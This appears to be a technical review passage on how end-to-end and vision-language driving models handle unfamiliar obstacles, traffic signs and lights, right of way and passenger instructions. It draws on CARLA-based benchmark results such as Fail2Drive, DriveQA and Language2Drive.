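The same shortcuts can make a car react when it should drive on. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a construction site stands to the right of the ego vehicle's lane without obstructing it. SimLingo slowed and prepared to move left, but then usually continued normally. PlanT 2.0 carried out the whole evasive manoeuvre. It also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because cones stand in a similar position at CARLA's construction sites. Such a swerve could take the car into other traffic.

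These errors lowered scores less than the crashes did. SimLingo's harmonic mean on routes with irrelevant objects was 86.8, only 5.9% lower than on the matched standard routes. But SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 both drove about 10% slower on the routes with irrelevant objects, which barely affects the scores.

TFv6 is good at stopping but stops too readily. Bulat and colleagues tested it with a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside, and it failed to continue in 20 of 36 runs, including some when its lane was clear. A useful test therefore needs both passable and blocked roads.

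### Does pretraining supply common sense?

Developers often argue that a VLM brings common sense from the web to driving. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for rare situations, which driving data covers poorly. A model trained on web images has very probably seen hay bales and trampolines, so it should recognise them as solid objects even if they never appeared in its driving data.

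SimLingo's harmonic mean fell by 23.1%, a larger drop than for TransFuser++ or HiP-AD, neither of which has a language model. Gerstenecker and colleagues concluded that VLM pretraining alone does not necessarily help a model generalise.

SimLingo did transfer well to scenes in which it had to slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Its harmonic mean fell by only 9.0% there. CARLA's training data is a more likely explanation than pretraining, because HiP-AD lost only 5.6%, PlanT 2.0 lost 6.2% and TransFuser++ lost 7.8% on the same scenes, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't process camera images at all. The training data has many examples of slowing down for something ahead, so the models probably only had to extend a familiar response to a new object. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD still often misclassified or ignored low animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

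Newer results on Fail2Drive show the same pattern. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small gate to SimLingo that controls at each frame whether the model writes text before driving. Zhong and colleagues further train a SimLingo-type model on its own mistakes. BevAD is a camera-based model without language. The table compares these models with TFv6 and BridgeDrive.

| Model | Language model? | Harmonic mean, standard routes | Harmonic mean, changed routes | Drop |
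| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLUE | Yes | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| RoG-DAgger | Yes | 81.9 | 68.1 | 16.8% |
| BevAD | No | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| TFv6 | No | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | No | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |

All three models without language do better on the changed routes than the two with it. This shows that a model can generalise better than SimLingo without language pretraining. It doesn't show that the pretraining does harm, because the three models also have more sensors. BevAD uses six cameras and the other two have lidar, while SimLingo and its descendants have one front camera.

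SimLingo's language model is also small, with about one billion parameters, and a better one might bring more common sense. Zhong and colleagues replaced it with the newer Qwen3-VL-2B and got a similar success rate on Bench2Drive, 65.2% compared with 67.3% for the original. But Bench2Drive consists mostly of familiar situations, where common sense may matter less.

Having the model write out its reasoning does not reliably make it apply the knowledge either. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo with and without its text on Bench2Drive. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Their gate raised SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 55.0% to 59.0%, but the model's relative drop in success on those routes stayed almost the same.

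*Poutine* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a VLM with 3 billion parameters, trained on captioned driving videos and tested on unusual scenes recorded by Waymo. Leaving out either the captions or a set of 10,000 driving videos from Japan lowered the model's score. This supports training on language and broader driving data, but it is weak evidence about what the model had already learned from the web. The test was also open-loop, so it couldn't show whether the model would wait at a blocked road.

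A cleaner experiment than any of these comparisons would train the same network twice on the same driving data, once starting from web-trained weights and once from scratch, and test both versions on Fail2Drive.

### What fine-tuning may erase

One possible explanation for SimLingo's results is that the original VLM lost useful knowledge while learning to drive. Gao and colleagues warn that a model can lose pretrained abilities when it learns to predict actions, a task very unlike its earlier ones. *AutoMoT* (2026) also links fine-tuning on driving data to overfitting and "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old abilities.

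Forgetting is still a hypothesis for blocked roads. Fine-tuning might have erased SimLingo's knowledge that a truck across the road is impassable, or SimLingo might still represent this fact but never have learned to stop in response. Fail2Drive doesn't establish which explanation is correct. Researchers could start by asking the VLM about the same blocked road before and after fine-tuning. If it still answered correctly afterwards, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the crash.

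Gao and colleagues tried to preserve the knowledge by using one model to reason about the scene and write a detailed instruction, and another to turn that instruction into a path. Their system beat the previous best driving score on 11 rare Bench2Drive scenarios by 8.0 points. But they also gave it much more detailed language labels, so the gain can't be attributed to preserved knowledge alone. Bench2Drive also reuses CARLA's standard types of situation, which are not new to the models even if they are rare on real roads.

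The best direct evidence that fine-tuning can erase a response comes from a warehouse robot. Bulat and colleagues fine-tuned its navigation model on two ways of narrowing an aisle, and tested it before and after on a held-out third way, which used stacks of cartons. The original model stopped in all 15 runs with a blocked gap but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs with an open one. After fine-tuning of the whole network, it passed cleanly in all 35 open runs but never stopped at a blocked gap, and all 15 blocked runs ended in contact.

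The gaps were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the experiment isolates its effect on the robot's behaviour. It shows that fine-tuning can cause such a loss, but not that it did so in SimLingo, because the robot isn't a car and its model isn't a VLM. Average decision accuracy over the three kinds of aisle rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so the loss would have been easy to miss without checking the blocked gaps separately.

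### Teaching a model to stop

If missing examples are the main cause, more varied training should help. Zhong and colleagues let their SimLingo-type model drive in CARLA and had a rule-based expert take over around its mistakes. They then trained it on about 51,000 samples from these drives, mixed with the original data. On Fail2Drive scenarios that require new behaviour, the new model had a harmonic mean of 62.0, compared with 31.2 for the original SimLingo. It succeeded on 80% of blocked-road runs, although its training routes did not include that exact scenario. The team hypothesizes that it learned a general habit of slowing or stopping when something blocks its path.

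The habit has a drawback on routes with a construction site beside the lane, where the new model succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 100% on the matched routes without one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it became too cautious and ran out of time. The model also still struggled to steer around unfamiliar objects, succeeding in 30% of runs. It did no better on the matched routes with familiar obstacles, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the failures.

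Another approach leaves the driving model unchanged and limits its actions. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that overrides unsafe commands and uses radar to detect obstacles whether or not the model recognises them. The guard raised the success rate on Fail2Drive by 15%. It can stop the car but can't plan a way around the obstacle, so some of the collisions it prevented became timeouts.

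## Misread signs, signals and right of way

A radar guard can stop a car in front of a hay bale but not at a red light, because nothing solid is in the way. To obey the light, a driving model has to get five things right. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left at a junction where a red arrow controls its lane and a round green light controls the lane going straight on. The model could fail at any of these steps:

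- **Knowing the rule:** It doesn't know that a red arrow forbids the turn.
- **Reading the sign or light:** It takes the arrow for green.
- **Deciding whether the signal applies:** It reads both lights correctly but follows the round green one, which is for the next lane.
- **Deciding who has priority:** The arrow goes out, the round green light now covers both lanes, and the car turns in front of an oncoming car that has priority.
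- **Complying:** It writes that it must wait, but the car rolls over the line.

In all five cases, the car enters the junction when it shouldn't, so researchers can't tell the cases apart by counting infractions. They need tests that isolate one or two of the steps.

### Knowing the rules

In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar gave language models the kind of exam that learner drivers take. The text part of their benchmark, *DriveQA* (2025), has 26,143 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, and people then checked the questions and discarded ambiguous ones. A trained human can answer every question correctly.

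The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three difficult categories and across all 19. Every model in it received relevant handbook passages and a prompt to reason step by step.

| Model | Speed and distance limits | Parking | Right of way and lanes at intersections | All categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 9B | 64.9 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 87.3 |
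| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.4 | 46.5 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 72.7 | 86.1 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 92.0 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal with parking and intersections, but every model still got about a quarter of the questions on limits wrong. Wei and colleagues attribute this to weak numerical reasoning. Limits also differ between states, so the errors may instead come from passages in the wrong state's handbook.

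GPT-4o's score of 92.0% may be inflated because GPT-4o also wrote the questions. Easy wrong options probably raised the score too. On a set of 1,249 questions with more plausible wrong answers, it scored 78.9%.

### Reading signs and lights

The image part of DriveQA tests models on 220 US traffic signs placed in CARLA, with varied weather, time of day, distance and camera angle. GPT-4o identified about 94% of the signs. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 identified between 21% and 27%, depending on the type of sign, which is about the same as guessing among four options. Fine-tuning raised this to between 72% and 89%. It also raised the accuracy of Mini-InternVL, which has only 2 billion parameters, from between 45% and 66% to more than 91% on every type. Mini-InternVL's accuracy on playground signs rose from zero to 88%.

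The choice of wrong options also affects scores here. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.1% to 79.4% when the wrong options all came from the same category as the right answer. For signs with numbers, the model then had to choose among numbers. This is closer to what a driver has to do, because a driver must tell a speed limit of 45 from one of 75 as well as from a dead-end sign.

GPT-4o scored 84.7% on 1,303 real street images. Fine-tuning Mini-InternVL on the simulated signs raised its score on these images from 57.3% to 68.6%, a much smaller gain than in the simulator.

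Real scenes were even harder. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Tian and colleagues built the VLADBench benchmark from 12 public driving data sets, choosing scenes in which the relevant objects were not immediately obvious. On signs, lights and road markings, GPT-4o scored 69.1 and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 70.8.

On most tasks, accuracy makes up 80% of these scores and answering in the required format makes up the other 20%. If GPT-4o always used the right format, it answered about 61% of the questions correctly. A model that always followed the format would score 20 even if every answer was wrong. Senna's VLM scored 10.3, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer, and its score is weak evidence of whether it can read signs.

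In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well models read traffic lights while driving towards them, which questions about still images don't show. They froze the lights at red or green and checked the colour given in each reasoning trace. The table shows what percentage of the traces that mentioned the light gave the right colour.

| Light and distance | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
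| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, more than 20 m | 100 | 99.6 | 82.6 |
| Red, 10 to 20 m | 80.7 | 97.8 | 84.1 |
| Red, less than 10 m | 54.0 | 72.1 | 87.3 |
| Green, more than 20 m | 76.9 | 86.1 | 92.5 |
| Green, 10 to 20 m | 68.5 | 40.9 | 92.3 |
| Green, less than 10 m | 70.4 | 93.8 | 95.6 |

ORION's errors at red lights are the most worrying. It misidentified nearby red lights as green almost half the time, and its accuracy fell as the car approached, even though the light looked bigger. This is possibly because a light close to the car is near the top edge of the image or outside it. Alpamayo R1's low score of 40.9% is for green lights, where an error is more likely to cause a needless stop than a crash. As with invented objects, CARLA's unfamiliar images may explain some of the Alpamayo models' errors but not ORION's.

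When Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the light, its accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, but it often didn't mention the light. At 10 to 20 metres from a red light, it mentioned the light in only 50.8% of traces and reported it correctly in about 43% of all traces. ORION always mentioned the light at this distance and got it right in 81% of traces. Within 10 metres, Alpamayo 1.5 did better, with about 77% of all traces correct compared with 46% for ORION. Leaving out the light is probably less harmful than getting its colour wrong, because Alpamayo's trajectory generator can also use the images directly.

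Each model made only nine runs per colour, three at each of three junctions, and produced up to ten traces a second. ORION's 54.0% could therefore mean that it switched between reading the light correctly and misreading it on every approach, or that it misread the light throughout some approaches and read it correctly throughout others.

### Scattered and persistent errors

Suppose a model reads a traffic light ten times a second during a three-second approach, and 90% of its readings are correct. On average, three of the 30 readings will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a car that acted on each reading separately would act on at least one wrong reading in about 96% of approaches.

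Memory can fix this. If the car goes by the majority of its last five readings, it is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong. The probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or less than 1% at any given moment. A majority over all 30 readings would practically never be wrong.

Now suppose the model reads the light correctly throughout nine of ten approaches and wrongly throughout the tenth, perhaps because low sun washes out the colour. Its accuracy per reading is still 90%, but all 30 readings in the tenth approach give the same wrong colour, so a majority vote cannot correct them. The car needs different evidence, such as a second camera or cross traffic moving through the junction.

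Real errors probably fall between these extremes, since glare or a passing truck affects several frames in a row. A vote over more readings would correct more of these errors, but the car would take longer to detect a real change. With a five-reading vote, the car accepts a new colour on the third new reading, 0.2 seconds after the first. With a 30-reading vote, it accepts the colour on the 16th new reading, 1.5 seconds after the first, and at 15 m/s it travels more than 22 metres in that time.

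ORION has a memory of earlier frames but still misread nearby red lights. Either it repeated the same error from frame to frame, or it doesn't use correct readings from earlier frames to override a wrong one.

### Finding the light that applies

A model can read every signal's colour correctly and still make a persistent error by following a light meant for another lane. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* with 5,147 real images of junctions. For each image, a model had to give the colour of the relevant signal and a verdict of "go" or "stop" for each of four manoeuvres: going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. If no signal controlled a manoeuvre, the correct verdict was "go".

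The false-go rate in the table is the share of "stop" cases that the model called "go", and the false-stop rate is the share of "go" cases that it called "stop". All figures are percentages.

| Model | Colour correct | Verdict correct | False-go | False-stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 91.3 | 28.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.1 | 77.8 | 27.5 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.5 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 32.1 |
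| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 54.4 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 48.8 |
| Zou and colleagues' own model | 90.2 | 93.6 | 13.7 | 4.2 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model gave the right verdict 91.3% of the time but would still have sent the car through more than a quarter of its stop signals. Both figures are possible because, judging from the error rates, only about 24% of the cases are "stop". A program that always answered "go" would therefore be right about 76% of the time. Of the three general models without fine-tuning, only Qwen3.6 beat that, and only narrowly. The three models' scores may be low partly because the rule that no signal means "go" is a convention of the benchmark.

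The best model has 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the fine-tuned Qwen model. It first locates the traffic lights, then gathers evidence for each manoeuvre separately. This suggests a design suited to the task matters more here than size. However, its false-go rate of 13.7% is still far too high for safe driving.

Zou and colleagues' colour measure also requires the model to pick the right signal, so it doesn't separate misreading a colour from picking the wrong signal. VLADBench gives better evidence that matching signals to lanes is difficult in itself. On questions about how signs and lights relate to each other and to lanes, GPT-4o scored 49.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 47.9. Li and colleagues had included descriptions of the signs, lights or lanes in some of these questions. The descriptions improved scores by up to 37%, but scores remained poor, so failing to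 see the signals can't be the whole problem.

### Deciding who goes first

DriveQA's other image questions show several cars arriving at a junction without signs or lights. The question states where each car is going, and the model has to work out who must yield or in what order the cars should go. GPT-4o got between 50.5% and 60.4% right, depending on the type of junction and the camera position. It scored 97.3% on text questions about intersections. Those questions came with handbook passages and also covered matters such as choosing a lane, but the gap is so large that missing knowledge is unlikely to explain it. GPT-4o seems to have trouble working out from the picture which car is on whose right.

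Fine-tuning helped here too. Mini-InternVL rose from about chance level to between 74% and 87%. LLaVA-1.5 reached only 55% to 71%, and it did worse with the view from a car than with the view from above. Wei and colleagues concluded that even fine-tuned models struggle with the subtler cases.

VLADBench seems to contradict this, because models did better on right of way than on signs. GPT-4o scored 79.0 on right of way and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 80.6. But the right-of-way questions cover only priority between the ego vehicle and other road users, which is simpler than working out the order of several cars.

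Some situations involve more than one rule. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer general models on questions about CARLA scenes, based on the traffic rules of five countries. The questions range from those with a single rule to those with two conflicting rules, where one requires an action and the other forbids it. A police officer waving a car through a red light would be one such conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

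| Rules involved | GPT-5 pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rule | 86.9 | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| Two about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7 | 77.2 | 82.2 |
| Two about other road users | 72.1 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| One of each | 69.8 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| Two that conflict | 44.2 | 43.1 | 44.0 |

Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of these questions, so the questions aren't hard for people. Vision explains little of the models' difficulty with conflicts, since replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score only from 44.2% to 47.4%. Fine-tuning helped more. Qwen3-VL-8B got 40.9% of the conflicts right with step-by-step prompting and retrieved rules, and adding fine-tuning raised that to 60.2%. The three models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

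Driving models must also handle other drivers who ignore right of way. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a vehicle crosses a junction although the ego vehicle has priority. In standard CARLA scenarios this vehicle is always an emergency vehicle, but Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary car. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 then collided noticeably more often. Both models appear to have learned the shortcut that only emergency vehicles cross when another vehicle has priority.

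PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so poor vision can't explain its crashes. The ego vehicle had priority, so the crashes didn't come from an error about right of way either. A safe driver also has to predict whether the other car will yield, and that car's speed is better evidence of this than flashing lights.

### Complying with the rule

Fail2Drive also tests models on stop signs partly covered by snow, stickers or other textures. SimLingo committed stop infractions in 6% of scenarios with clean signs and 33% with altered ones. The failures occurred with the snow and sticker textures, which hide the most of the sign. The other three models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely were unaffected. PlanT 2.0 does not receive the texture as input, so its result means little. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ use cameras, so their results show that a camera-based model can cope with such signs.

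In SimLingo's failures, the car stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction. The model must therefore have recognised the stop sign, or at least something that called for a stop. The altered texture still caused the error, perhaps because SimLingo uses the sign's appearance to judge how far away it is. If so, this is a perception problem that teaching the model what stop signs mean wouldn't solve.

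The infraction count also overstates the danger because it includes cars that stop a few metres early. Stopping early is much safer than driving straight through, unless the car then enters the junction without stopping again where it can see the cross traffic.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests planners that are not VLMs and do not have to read signs, because the simulator supplies sign information as data instead of images. Automatic checkers detect violations of the rules for 34 signs. In many scenes, breaking the rule offers an advantage, such as a shorter route through a no-entry sign. Planners without explicit access to the rules obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases.

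Those low scores are unsurprising, since the planners had not been taught what most of the signs required. After the researchers extended PlanT 2.0 to take in the type of sign and fine-tuned it on good examples, its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they then hid the type of sign and left only an unlabelled object in its place, the score fell to 15.4% on a matched set of scenes. The planner had therefore learned to respond to the signs and not just to drive more cautiously.

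In most of its remaining failures, the model obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination, for example because it crashed or left the road. This happened in 24.7% of runs, while the model broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%. More than a third of these violations occurred at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the car has to deal with other road users.

It is less clear whether teaching a VLM the rules in words improves its driving. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL-2.5-8B on DriveQA, its average error in predicting trajectories in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres. Ma and colleagues reduced the error to 2.53 metres by training the same model on DriveCombo. But these are open-loop tests, and Wei and colleagues point out that nuScenes is mostly uneventful and has few signs, so a smaller error there doesn't show that the model obeys more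 rules.

A more direct method rewards compliance during training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into logical checks on speed, following distance and priority. For each scene, the driving VLA proposes several actions, and a simple vehicle model projects where each would lead. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The reward averages these scores, adds a small bonus for satisfied rules and subtracts a penalty for departing from an expert driver's action. The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, with no violations of the priority rules.

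The priority check is lenient because a car passes if it begins to slow down, whether or not it stops in time. The rules the checker applies also depend on a second VLM's description of the scene. If that VLM misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the checker doesn't apply the relevant rule, and driving on doesn't count as a violation. The evaluation was open-loop, using recorded CARLA data.

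## Instructions that are ignored, ambiguous or unsafe

Traffic rules often leave a car several legal options, and a passenger's instruction determines which one it should take. If a passenger says "turn left" and the car doesn't end up on the road the passenger meant, the model may have ignored the instruction, or started the turn and stopped halfway. If two roads branched off to the left, the instruction was ambiguous and the model may have picked the wrong one. If the road on the left was closed, the car was right not to obey.

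Counting obeyed instructions doesn't separate these cases. It doesn't even show that an instruction had an effect, because a car that was going to turn left anyway will appear to obey an instruction to turn left.

### The same scene with two instructions

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the instruction makes a difference by running every scene twice. Each scene offers two safe and legal options, such as turning left and going straight on. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, ego history and random seed, and only the instruction differs. The camera images then diverge as the car moves.

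A program then checks the path the car drove. To succeed, the car must do everything the instruction asked without also satisfying the scene's other instruction, and it must pass checks on safety, progress and timing. A driver program with access to hidden simulator data completed both versions of every scene, so both instructions can be followed.

Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first run of a pair succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *s*₂ be the same for the second run. The two main scores are

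individual success rate = 100 × average of (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2

paired success rate = 100 × average of *s*₁*s*₂

If a car always turns left and is tested on scenes where the instructions are "turn left" and "go straight", *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₂ is 0 in every pair. Its individual success averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, a score of 50, and its paired success averages 1 × 0 = 0, a score of 0.

Six driving VLAs were each tested on 64 scenes in CARLA, with two instructions per scene and three wordings of each instruction, for a total of 384 runs, or 192 pairs, per model. Only 118 of the 2,304 runs succeeded. In 110 of those 118 (93.2%), the same model failed the other instruction in the pair. LMDrive, a 2024 model trained in CARLA, had the highest success rate on single runs, at 12.2%, but never succeeded on both instructions in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each did so twice.

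In 30 pairs built from reconstructed real scenes in AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, which gave it a safety score of 100%. Its driving score was 97.17, but its individual success rate was 11.7% and its paired success rate was zero. The driving score, which differs from CARLA's, measures how far the car gets along a reference path for the instruction. Any position within five metres of that path counts, and this usually includes the next lane. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, although it failed to change lanes.

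### Does a zero mean that the model ignores language?

The paired success rate alone can't establish that these models ignore their passengers' instructions. A model could understand every instruction but drive so badly that it completes only 8% of tasks, at random. Whenever it succeeded at one instruction, it would have an 8% chance of succeeding at the other, so 92% of its successes would be unpaired. That is very close to 93.2%, and Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each have an individual success rate of roughly 8% in CARLA.

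A model that ignores language can also score above zero. Suppose a model drives perfectly but turns left with probability *q* and goes straight with probability 1 − *q*, whatever the passenger says. It completes both instructions with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which can be as high as 25%. You et al. make this point themselves and recommend repeating the runs without the instruction.

The size of the response is better evidence. In AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5's positions under two opposed instructions typically differed by 0.15 metres, and its speeds in the speed tasks by 0.21 km/h. Some of these tasks have narrow target ranges. One requires 19.25 to 20.75 km/h in the first run and 21.25 to 22.75 km/h in the second, so a model could change its speed in the right direction and still fail. But even this task requires a change of at least 0.5 km/h, more than twice Alpamayo's typical response. The model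 seems to have largely ignored its instructions in these scenes.

SimLingo's positions differed by 2.61 metres and its speeds by 3.51 km/h, yet it completed only one of the 30 pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Cartender* that SimLingo responds to language. In open-loop tests, removing the instruction moved its planned path by 2.5 metres, compared with 0.18 metres for LMDrive and 0.06 metres for Qwen-Drive, an open model from 2026. When they gave SimLingo two feasible instructions for the same scene, its plans satisfied both in 50% of pairs, compared with 21.1% for Qwen-Drive and 3.2% for LMDrive. The models faced different scenes, so these figures aren't a ranking.

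In an open-loop test, no controller has to follow the planned path, so poor steering can't cause a wrong plan. You et al. tested four systems on 441 pairs of instructions for real scenes recorded by Waymo. Suitable paths for the two instructions in each pair were almost 4 metres apart on average, but the systems' plans differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. The systems were failing to choose a different behaviour when the instruction changed.

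A model that follows instructions in one scene can fail to follow them in another. In one CARLA scene, Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow vehicle when told to overtake and stayed behind it when told to stay. In another, it overtook a slow truck despite the instruction "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck".

### Instructions that a model was never taught

A model may also fail because its training did not include that kind of instruction. The table lists the instructions each model normally takes and its CARLA results, in percent.

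| Model | Usual instructions | Individual success | Paired success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMDrive | Navigation sentences in CARLA | 12.2 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Directions such as "turn left in 200m" | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| SimLingo | Route points or commands, plus varied instructions for the same CARLA scene | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | A fixed command, plus text | 1.8 | 0 |
| OneVL | A command in the format of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives | 0.5 | 0 |
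| Impromptu VLA | None | 0.3 | 0 |

The released version of Impromptu VLA had no training on instructions, so its result was almost certain in advance. For the other models, a request such as "Park in space B204" is very different from ordinary route directions.

In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) tested only ordinary turns. They recorded 321 approaches to real junctions and froze each recording 15 and 5 metres before the stop line. They then asked the models for legal manoeuvres other than the one the human driver made. The table gives the percentage of plans that contained the requested manoeuvre. The figure in brackets is the gain in percentage points over the same model's plans without an instruction, some of which matched the request by chance.

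| Model | 15 metres before the line | 5 metres before the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (+2) | 27 (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 (+8) | 10 (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55 (+31) | 25 (+18) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43 (+19) | 34 (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and fixed command | 78 (+54) | 89 (+77) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29 (0) | 27 (0) |

Qwen-Drive can plan these turns, since it did so in most cases when it also received one of its fixed commands. Its weakness is translating a sentence into the right manoeuvre.

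Alpamayo 1.5 gained only 2 points even though NVIDIA designed it to take turn directions, so the format of the instruction can't be the reason. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer gave it one camera instead of four, which may have hurt it. The ego history is another likely cause, because it shows how the human driver approached the junction and so points to a different manoeuvre from the one requested. At the stop line, the instruction improved the fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super by 3 points with the recorded approach and by 15 points when the researchers made the car appear parked. They did this by changing the images as well as the ego history, so the ego history may not explain the whole difference.

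Fine-tuning all four models on drives with spoken directions from a navigation app cut the average error of their predicted trajectories by 23% to 59%, but much of the improvement remained when the directions were removed. A model can therefore get much better at predicting where a driver will go without getting better at following directions.

### Types of request and choice of words

The next table gives individual success rates in CARLA for the three best models in Language2Drive, in percent. Each figure comes from 96 runs.

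| Type of request | Example | LMDrive | Alpamayo 1.5 | SimLingo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One manoeuvre | "Turn left at this intersection." | 13.5 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Sustained behaviour | "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." | 22.9 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Named place | "Park in space B204." | 6.3 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Several steps | "First visit B208, then go to F206." | 6.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

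All seven successes in the last row came from instructions to keep doing something until an event occurred. Together, the six models failed all 504 runs in which the car had to visit places in order, use a fallback if a space was occupied, or return to a remembered place.

Many of these runs started but never finished. When told to park in B204, and then in the neighbouring B205, Alpamayo 1.5 drove more than 160 metres each time without parking in either. The standard is strict, because the car must fit inside the space almost exactly and stand still for three seconds. Failures on longer instructions are also weak evidence about a model's memory, since a car that can't reach the first place is never tested on whether it remembers the second.

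Under looser criteria, which may not require the car to stop in the space, for example, the paired success rate in CARLA rises from 1.0% to 30.7% for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 1.0% to 35.9% for SimLingo. This suggests that many runs came close to meeting the stricter ones. But the looser criteria don't always require the car to avoid the other option, so one path can sometimes satisfy both instructions.

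No model completed both instructions of a pair under all three wordings. SimLingo completed 15 instructions in at least one wording but failed nine of those in another. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 16 in at least one wording but failed 12 of those in another. At one junction, SimLingo turned left under all three wordings of the instruction, so it had evidently understood them, but it failed the safety check in two of the runs. The team ran each wording only once, so some of these differences may be variation between runs.

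LMDrive was much more consistent, failing only 3 of its 17 instructions when they were reworded. This consistency probably comes from default behaviour that happened to match the request, because LMDrive never completed the opposite instruction and its plans barely change when the instruction is removed.

### Ambiguous directions

In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) show their model failing at a Y-shaped junction after the command "go straight". The road splits into a left and a right branch, and the command fits neither. The model commits to neither branch, and its planned path runs into the area between them. They attribute the failure to NAVSIM's command set, which distinguishes only left, straight and right.

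The training objective may contribute too. One version of the model learns by minimising the distance between its path and the human driver's. Suppose that half of the drivers at such forks end up *a* metres to the left and half *a* metres to the right. A plan that ends anywhere between them, *y* metres from the middle, has an average sideways error of

½(*a* − *y*) + ½(*a* + *y*) = *a*

The error is the same for every *y*, so this objective doesn't penalise a path down the middle more than a path along one of the branches. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they show only one such failure.

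More precise commands would help at the fork, but passengers don't give directions the way navigation apps do. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared a passenger's directions with those of Google Maps for the same 87 manoeuvres. The app named the road 93% of the time and the passenger 1% of the time. The passenger used words such as "here" or "now" in 44% of cases, compared with 1% for the app. A direction such as "right here" makes sense only with the view from the car at that moment. Only one passenger took part in the study, but the habit is a familiar one.

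A human driver who was unsure about an instruction would ask for clarification. Language2Drive has no cases in which asking is the correct response, so its results can't show whether a model can detect unclear instructions.

### Requests that a car should refuse

LMDrive's CARLA benchmark (2024) occasionally includes misleading instructions, which are unsafe or impossible to follow in the scene. The model should drive safely until it receives the next valid instruction.

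Language2Drive includes six unsafe requests. Two are to park in an occupied space, and the others are to overtake dangerously, follow less than a second behind another vehicle, speed, or cut in. Depending on the case, the car should refuse, do something safe instead, or carry out a safer version of the request.

Across the six models, the car passed the safety check in 7 of 36 runs and gave the right response in 3, all of them refusals. It did the forbidden thing in only 3 runs, 2 of them with Alpamayo 1.5, so most of the unsafe runs did not involve obeying the request. SimLingo, for example, failed the safety check in all six of its runs but never carried out the forbidden request.

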